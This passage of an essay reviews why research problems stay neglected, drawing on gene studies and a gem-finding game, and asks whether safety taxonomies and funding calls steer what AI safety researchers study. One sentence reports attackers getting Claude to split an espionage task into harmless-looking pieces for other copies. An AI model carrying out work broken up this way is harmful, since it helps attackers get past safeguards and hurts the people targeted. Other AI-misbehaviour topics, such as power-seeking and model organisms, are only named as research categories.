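The lack of a ready method does not fully explain why some genes are neglected, because by 2015 many neglected genes had a usable method but still no researchers. Stoeger and colleagues found that 27 percent of genes had never had the equivalent of a full publication, although data that could guide experiments already existed for 83 percent of those. The 16 percent of genes that scientists had reported on by 1991 still accounted for 49 percent of the literature in 2015.

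Career prospects may be part of the reason. Junior scientists who had published on the least-studied fifth of genes were less likely to go on to lead a research group, which is roughly what happens to Alice. This is a correlation, and weaker scientists may have ended up with the unpopular genes. Exploratory grants from the US National Institutes of Health didn't correct the imbalance, since the research they funded was about as concentrated on popular genes as the rest of the literature.

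Researchers also drop unfamiliar genes after finding them. According to *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* (2024), large experiments often turn up understudied genes, but scientists shift their focus to familiar ones when they summarise and write up the results. They must have noticed the understudied genes, but may have lacked good tools for following them up.

### An experiment with hidden gems

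The genetic data can't easily show what would have happened if scientists had started with different information. Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024) tested this in an online game with 180 participants, described in *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*, a working paper that hasn't been peer reviewed. Each group of five players faced five mountains, and each mountain hid a topaz (60 percent chance), a ruby (20 percent) or a diamond (20 percent). Players took turns choosing a mountain, saw what everyone had found, and then chose again. Several players could pick the same mountain and each receive the full value of its gem. In some rounds, the experimenters revealed one gem at the start.

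In one version, a topaz was worth 1, a ruby 6 and a diamond 11. An unknown mountain was then worth

$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 6 + 0.2 \times 11 = 4$$

on average. If the experimenters reveal a ruby, a player who explores instead of taking it gives up 2 in the first period. Exploring has a 20 percent chance of finding a diamond, which is worth 5 more than the ruby in the second period, for an expected gain of 1. A selfish player therefore takes the ruby twice and earns 12. If the experimenters reveal nothing, the players spread out over all five mountains and probably find a diamond, and each earns about 13 on average. Knowing where a fairly good gem is makes everyone slightly worse off, because each player would prefer somebody else to take the risk of exploring.

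The participants behaved much as this predicts. Over 720 rounds, revealing a ruby lowered group earnings by about 5 percent compared with revealing nothing, and made groups 56 percent less likely to find a diamond when there was one. Revealing a topaz had no significant effect. The ruby's effect weakened when each mountain paid only the first three players who chose it, and disappeared when each mountain paid only one.

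Hoelzemann and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in research on thousands of diseases. Where scientists had found a moderately promising gene before 2000, a later breakthrough was 16 percentage points less likely than where they had found only weak leads. In 1982, for example, a study moderately linked Tangier disease, which causes very low levels of "good" cholesterol, to a gene called APOA1. Follow-up research focused on that gene, and scientists didn't identify the real cause, ABCA1, until 1999. The pattern could have arisen because some diseases are harder to solve, but it held up when the economists also used the genetic overlap between humans and mice, which makes some genes cheaper to study for reasons unrelated to the disease.

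### What carries over to AI safety

These studies make it plausible that researchers crowd onto familiar problems for reasons other than the problems' importance. The game is probably most like research on a safety technique that works fairly well. If an alignment method gives steady improvements on current models, each team has a reason to refine it and leave riskier ideas to others, even if the field would gain from more exploration. Safety researchers publish many of their results, so a team that waits can often use what others discover, as the players who shared a mountain could.

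But the game can't test what happens when there is no method. Any player can explore an unknown mountain by choosing it, and sees the gem as soon as the whole group has chosen. Someone who studies AI philosophical competence may work for years without knowing whether she has found anything. The neglected genes are also an imperfect match, because biologists could already study many of them. They are better evidence that problems stay neglected even after a method exists than that problems disappear because no method exists.

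Genetics also has a fixed list of about 19,000 genes to study, with rough measures of how important each one is. AI safety has no agreed list of problems, and the people who write such lists also disagree about which problems are important. The field is also young and growing fast, so it may be far from the model's steady state. The next few hundred newcomers might take up a hard problem that looks abandoned this year.

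### Problems that later gained a method

Scientists have solved some problems after long periods without progress. In the eighteenth century, they repeatedly failed to derive the moon's observed motion from Newton's laws, and a few suggested changing the law of gravity. In 1750, one of them worked out how to apply the existing laws. Kuhn uses the case to show how scientists kept to the rules. It also shows that people can persist with a problem for decades if they are confident it has a solution. Few AI safety researchers have that confidence about metaphilosophy.

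By contrast, early experimenters who measured electrical attraction with devices such as the pan balance got inconsistent results and attracted little attention. Coulomb succeeded because he had a theory he could use to work out what kind of apparatus to build. Physicists also recorded patterns in scattered electrons before anyone had a theory that explained them. In both cases someone had to reformulate the problem before more measurement was useful, so hiring extra experimenters earlier might have achieved very little.

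Stoeger and colleagues give a newer example. The gene C1orf106 has the second-strongest genetic association with ulcerative colitis and often turned up in large experiments, but nobody followed it up for years, even though a suitable method was already established. Researchers eventually used that method, pulling the gene's protein out of cells along with whatever it binds to, and found that the protein helps regulate the junctions between cells.

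AI philosophical competence may be starting to attract attention, but it doesn't yet have a method. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, an interview with Dai, covers both that topic and illegible problems. The historical examples are all biased, though, because historians write about the problems that someone eventually solved. A problem that everyone gave up on in 1750 would be hard to find now.

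### A record that could settle the dispute

To answer this, a record would need to track people, because paper counts miss everyone who tried a problem and left without publishing. The list of problems would be fixed before anyone knew which would produce results, and would include Dai's and Dickens's problems as well as popular ones. Several people with different views of the field would rate each problem's importance in advance and note whether it had a ready method. Funders and training programmes would then log who started on each problem, how long they stayed, whether they produced anything, and where they went next.

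If Wentworth is right about selection, people working on problems without a method should leave sooner than people working on equally important problems that have one, and most should cite a lack of progress or funding. Flinching would show up earlier, in newcomers who express interest in a hard problem but never start work on it. If the defenders of tractability are right, researchers should stay longer on hard problems that they rate as far more important. If a method appears and researchers still don't take up the problem, as happened with many genes, the missing method wasn't the main obstacle.

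Testing Dai's argument requires different evidence. Someone would have to ask company leaders which open problems they know about before a release, then check whether they ever delayed a release because of a problem they understood.

Funders could also run an experiment by randomly assigning a one-year or three-year grant to each qualified applicant who wants to work on problems without a ready method, then counting how many are still working on those problems five years later.

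## Does the choice of taxonomy change what gets studied?

A funder offering grants for neglected problems has to list which topics qualify, and people disagree about how much such a list matters. Some think the headings steer research, because applicants write proposals to fit them, newcomers choose from the topics they can see, and a problem without a heading gets little work. Others think the headings only record choices already shaped by money, regulation and publishing, because researchers study what their employers and journals reward, and someone categorizes the results later.

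We would expect research to match a taxonomy's headings whether the taxonomy shaped the research or only described it, so a good match doesn't show which happened. Better evidence comes from headings that researchers ignored and from what happened after someone added a new one.

### Eighty papers from three companies

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They drew up 11 categories from earlier agendas and taxonomies, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They put each paper in the category that fitted it best, which left some categories empty, and also forecast which categories the companies would take up.

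| Category | Papers | Share | Forecast for company research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% | Stays well studied |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% | Stays well studied |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% | Stays well studied |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% | Stays well studied |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% | Grows somewhat |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% | Grows somewhat |
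| Safety by design | 2 | 3% | Gap persists |
| Unlearning | 2 | 3% | Grows somewhat |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | 1% | Gap persists |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% | Gap persists |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 | 0% | Grows somewhat |

The forecasts are based on three incentives: a company's reputation, the regulation it faces or expects, and whether the research makes its products more useful. All three favor training on human feedback, because it makes a chatbot less offensive, less likely to produce illegal content and much more helpful.

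Companies have weak incentives to work on the three categories with persistent gaps. A model organism is a fairly simple model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study it, much as biologists study mice. Publicity about such a model could alarm people, and a company that has shown how its products might fail may be easier to sue when they do. Safety by design means building AI on foundations that are easier to verify than today's, which doesn't improve this year's product. Multi-agent safety concerns harm from interactions between AI systems, and if several companies' systems cause an accident together, customers and regulators may not know whom to blame.

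This is decent evidence that taxonomies mostly record what gets studied rather than change it. Multi-agent problems had a name well before 2022, yet no company paper on them met the study's criteria. But Delaney and colleagues relied on judgement to assess the incentives, and an analyst could find an incentive to explain almost any pattern. Interpretability is hard to explain by incentives, since few customers notice it. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that its history and values may explain this better than incentives do.

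### How the forecasts have held up

The gap in *safety by design* seems to have persisted. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists far fewer outputs on Guaranteed-Safe AI and agent foundations than on interpretability. Much of the support for safety by design comes from outside the companies, as Delaney and colleagues expected. They noted that ARIA, a British government agency, was already putting £59 million into its Safeguarded AI programme.

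The gap in *model organisms* has probably narrowed. The same review includes an agenda on emergent misalignment, and the badly trained models used to study it are effectively model organisms, even if they aren't called that. But the review counts everyone's work, so it can't show whether the companies' share grew.

Research on *control* has grown, as forecast. Delaney and colleagues knew of only one paper that explicitly used the idea, and a year later the British government was offering grants for it.

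The forecast for *multi-agent safety* was accurate at first, then less so. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found that company work on AI agents was still "notably absent" up to March 2025. Since then, Google DeepMind has published on how agents interact and on traps that attackers could set for them, and has helped launch a large funding call. Delaney and colleagues had hedged this forecast because they expected the topic to become more relevant as companies built more agents. Repeating their count under the same rules for 2025 and 2026 would be a fairer test of all 11 forecasts.

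### Adding a category for deployment

Delaney and colleagues limited their study to research on developing safe systems and set aside research on systems already in use. None of their 11 categories covered, for example, teenagers becoming dependent on a chatbot after its release, so nobody could have used the categories to spot a lack of research on this.

Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published by five companies and six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025. Using keywords and then a language model, they picked out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sorted them into eight categories, including one for risks after deployment. Company research was concentrated in alignment and in testing, and very little of it fell into the deployment category.

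They then searched all the generative AI papers for words linked to high-stakes uses and risks, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Only 4 percent of company papers and 6 percent of university papers matched. (These are shares of all the generative AI papers, not of the 1,178 on safety.)

Companies were more interested in some topics on that list than in others. Strauss and colleagues divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions and found 8 company papers on misinformation against 53 from universities, and 9 against 53 on medicine. The figures for hallucinations and similar errors were 24 and 28, although universities had published more than twice as many generative AI papers overall. Hallucinations make a product worse, so companies have their own reasons to study them. This fits the incentive that Delaney and colleagues called usefulness.

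The 4 and 6 percent figures are rough. The medical search looked for "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", so it could miss a paper on chatbots that give patients bad advice. About three-quarters of the papers it did find had nothing to do with safety. The deployment category could also miss relevant work, because each paper could have only one category, and several papers on flattery and persuasion went under alignment. Strauss and colleagues also had language models estimate what share of testing papers dealt substantively with deployed systems, and the estimates ranged from 15 to 35 percent. Some of the missing work was therefore filed under other categories, but probably not enough to close the gap.

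Strauss and colleagues explain the gap by incentives and access to data. A company that publishes evidence of harm from its own product may lose customers or help someone sue it. Companies also hold the logs of what users ask and how models respond, and outsiders see only fragments. Universities have much less reason to hide a company's failures, so access to data is the better explanation for their low figure. If so, a funder who adds "deployment risks" to a call for proposals will get few good studies until companies share their logs. Strauss and colleagues propose giving accredited researchers tiered access, with legal protection for companies that take part.

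They also blame what they call "x-risk" ideology for drawing researchers towards speculative dangers inside the model. If they are right, ideas do affect what gets studied, though a philosophy that attracts people to a field has much more influence than a taxonomy.

### Multi-agent safety from name to funding

Multi-agent safety is a good test because its history is fairly easy to follow. The standard example of the danger is the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading programs helped to briefly wipe roughly a trillion dollars off the stock market, though none was meant to do so.

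| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1986 | Marvin Minsky publishes the earliest work that the 2026 funding call credits |
| 2020 | Allan Dafoe and others publish "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" |
| 2021 | DeepMind researchers release Melting Pot, a set of tests for cooperation between agents |
| 2022 to July 2024 | Delaney and colleagues find no company papers that fit the category |
| February 2025 | Lewis Hammond and others publish a taxonomy of multi-agent risks |
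| Late 2025 | The Shallow Review gives multi-agent work its own section |
| June 2026 | Five funders offer up to $10 million |
| Autumn 2026 | The funders expect to announce awards |

The name came decades before the publications, which followed slowly. The large funding call came last, so it can't have caused the papers of 2025. Smaller grants may have helped, since the Cooperative AI Foundation, a non-profit, was already supporting such research by 2024. The most obvious change in between was that companies began to deploy agents that act for their users, which let engineers test the problems described in the old warnings. This favours the view that headings record what gets studied rather than change it.

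A taxonomy of risks influenced the funding call for multi-agent safety research. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, which sets out the call's terms, names three papers as its inspiration. One of them, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025), sorts the dangers into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and adds seven factors that make them more likely. The funders replaced these headings with priorities that mostly name kinds of work applicants could do. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) lists four: testbeds, the science of agent networks, infrastructure for agents, and oversight and control.

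The call concentrates on agents that belong to different people or organisations. It includes the question of whether failures of markets, coordination or incentives make commercial interests unlikely to solve the problem, which is close to the reasoning that Delaney and colleagues used in 2024. It is sensible to distinguish these agents from those of a single company. In the breach of Hugging Face, a month after the call opened, nearly all the agents were copies of one company's model, so it was clear which developer to ask. OpenAI has strong reasons to study that kind of failure, but no company has the same reason to study what happens when its agents meet a competitor's. Both problems fall under the heading "multi-agent safety".

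The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* argues that researchers had anticipated such incidents. One of its examples is a 2025 espionage campaign in which the attackers had Claude break the work into harmless-looking pieces and hand them to other copies of Claude. The warnings seem to have been good, but they also show that naming a risk does little until someone with money or control over a system acts on it.

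### Whether awards follow the headings

The clearest attempt to steer research is the Alignment Project, a fund that the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched in 2025. *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* says UK AISI deliberately chose areas it thinks the safety community underrates.

The AI Security Institute's £15 million fund sorts research first by risk, then by academic discipline and method. According to UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*, projects must address how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they may attempt, or how to design systems that don't attempt them. Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme to Tackle Risks* mentions information theory and cryptography, computational complexity theory, cognitive science, and benchmark design among the disciplines and methods. A cryptographer who has never read a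 paper on misalignment can find her own subject in that list, but she couldn't find it in a list of risks.

The new funding was large enough to influence what gets studied. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight the year before. UK AISI reports that the Alignment Project later raised its first round to more than £27 million, for over 60 projects.

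Griffin (2026), in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*, reports that more than 800 applications came from 42 countries, and that the winners work in mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. That range resembles the headings, but we would need a count of awards under each heading to know how closely the funding matched them. Even a perfect match would be weak evidence that the headings changed what people studied, because researchers can describe projects they already had in mind in the funder's preferred terms. It would be stronger evidence if many of the winners had never worked on alignment before.

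The 2025 call from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) has the same difficulty. The funder sorted its listed areas mostly by method and gave priority to applications within them, so its awards should match its headings whether or not the list changed anyone's plans. The starred topics might be more informative, because if applications for them rose compared with similar unstarred topics, the stars probably had an effect.

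Some priority lists, such as Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (July 2026), have no grants attached. It arranges priorities by stage and puts infrastructure and institutions for AI agents under societal resilience. Its companion report on managing the risks of agents includes multi-agent stability as one of ten principles. Governments may act on this, but the list appeared a month after funders issued the $10 million call on the same topic.

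### Expert rankings

Funders who doubt their own categories can ask experts what to prioritise. In *Expert Survey*, 53 specialists rated 105 areas of technical research for importance and for tractability, meaning whether $10 million could buy significant progress. The areas they rated most promising included tests for particular dangerous capabilities, research on how abilities emerge as models grow, and oversight of agents.

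The survey covered areas of research, so its highest-ranked items were areas of research. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts judged 24 risks instead. They thought that even with pragmatic countermeasures, the chance of catastrophic harm would stay above 10 percent for several of them, including weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. A funder who read only the first survey would probably fund better tests, while one who read only the second might fund an economist. The two panels also differed, so the categories may not fully explain the different results, but they clearly limit what a panel can recommend.

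The survey covered a long list of 105 areas, but it encouraged experts to rate only those they knew, and people tend to think well of the subject they chose to work on. An area with no specialists therefore has nobody inclined to favor it, much as OpenAI doesn't track a danger it can't measure.

The way a funder combines ratings for importance and tractability can also change which area ranks first. Suppose one area scores 5 for importance and 2 for tractability, and another scores 4 for both. Multiplying the ratings gives 10 and 16, so the more important area ranks lower. *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, from the security company Irregular, ranks importance and cost-effectiveness separately, which shows differences that a single combined score would hide. The most cost-effective priorities are shared tools and procedures. Many of the most important ones are among the hardest to carry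 out and tend to need governments or deep technical research.

### Counting papers by searching for headings

Much of the evidence so far depends on counts, and the people who count papers usually find them by searching for headings that already exist. Let $n_j$ be the number of papers on problem $j$ and $r_j$ the share of them that a search finds. The count is then

$$\hat{n}_j = r_j\, n_j$$

A low count can mean that few people work on the problem (small $n_j$) or that the search missed papers about it (small $r_j$). If the search has no terms for the problem, $r_j$ is close to zero and the problem looks neglected no matter how many papers exist.

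Delaney and colleagues found zero papers on multi-agent safety, partly because of their search rules, and they say this understates the companies' work. DeepMind had published Melting Pot and other relevant studies, but these fell outside the count for reasons such as a first author who worked elsewhere, or a title like "Melting Pot 2.0" that contained none of the search terms.

An older study has the same problem on a larger scale. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, worked at CSET, the Georgetown research centre, with a map that groups scientific papers by who cites whom. They took three areas from existing overviews of the field: robustness, interpretability and reward learning, which means having a system learn its goals from people. They then proceeded in steps:

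1. They chose search terms for each area, such as "adversarial example", "explainab*" and "human feedback", and left out "distributional shift" because researchers use it too widely.
2. They kept the 42 clusters in which at least 5 percent of papers contained a search term and at least half were about AI.
3. They read 20 to 30 titles from each and kept 13 clusters.
4. They read a random sample of abstracts from those and dropped any cluster in which less than 40 percent of papers seemed relevant.

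Eight clusters remained, with 15,197 papers, or less than 1 percent of AI research. Using citations reduced the circularity, because a cluster can include papers that never use the search terms. But a cluster still had to contain enough of those terms to be noticed. None of the terms was about multi-agent safety, so the method could not directly find a cluster on it. Toner and Acharya acknowledge that their results depend on the search terms and that the three areas don't cover the whole field.

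They also found a ninth cluster, of 1,268 papers on the risks and future of AI, that didn't fit any of the three areas. A count by those areas would therefore leave out *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the paper in this cluster that did most to turn safety into a technical field.

Later studies reuse categories and papers from earlier ones, so they aren't independent checks. Toner and Acharya took their areas partly from a list of topics that Open Philanthropy had written for a fellowship. Delaney and colleagues consulted both Open Philanthropy and Toner and Acharya for their categories. Strauss and colleagues then reused part of Delaney and colleagues' collection of papers, and say their results broadly confirm both earlier studies. A funder's view of what mattered could therefore influence all three studies, and the funder could then mistake that view for an independent finding.

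Growth over time is also hard to interpret. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety went from about 300 links in 2024 to about 800 in 2025, but it estimates that the field grows by around 20 percent a year. If output grew at that rate, 300 links would have become 360, and the remaining increase, by a factor of about 2.2, would come from a more thorough search. The new section on multi-agent work in 2025 may partly reflect that search, or agendas that used to be listed elsewhere.

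### Evidence that could separate steering from recording

The first step is to count papers without relying on any taxonomy's headings. Researchers could draw a random sample of all AI papers, have readers describe each one in plain words, and only then sort the sample under several taxonomies. If work on a problem appears to increase after the problem gets a heading, and the random sample shows the same increase, the cause can't be that papers became easier to find.

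Even a real rise could come from a change in technology that also prompted the heading, so a comparison group is needed. Toner and Acharya describe something close to one. In 2016 the European Union passed the GDPR, a data protection law that some lawyers read as giving people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. The EU then came a close second to the United States in interpretability papers, and Toner and Acharya suggest that the law may have sped up European work. If so, a heading influenced research once the work it described became a possible legal duty. But the EU was also second in reward learning, which has little to do with the GDPR, so it may just be strong in both subjects.

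A funder could test whether its headings change what applicants propose. It could publish one call in two versions with the same budget and scope, one sorted by method and the other by risk, and send each to a random half of the universities on its mailing list. If the headings have an effect, the two groups will propose different projects, rather than much the same projects under different labels. Applicants would have to stay unaware of the other version, which is difficult in a small field.

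The multi-agent awards offer an easier test. Applicants who narrowly win a grant should be similar in most other ways to those who narrowly miss. If those who missed are still working on interactions between agents three years later, the call mostly paid for research that would have happened anyway. If they have gone back to studying single models, the money changed what the winners studied. That result alone wouldn't show that the heading had an effect, since a grant with no named topic might have kept the winners on the subject just as well.
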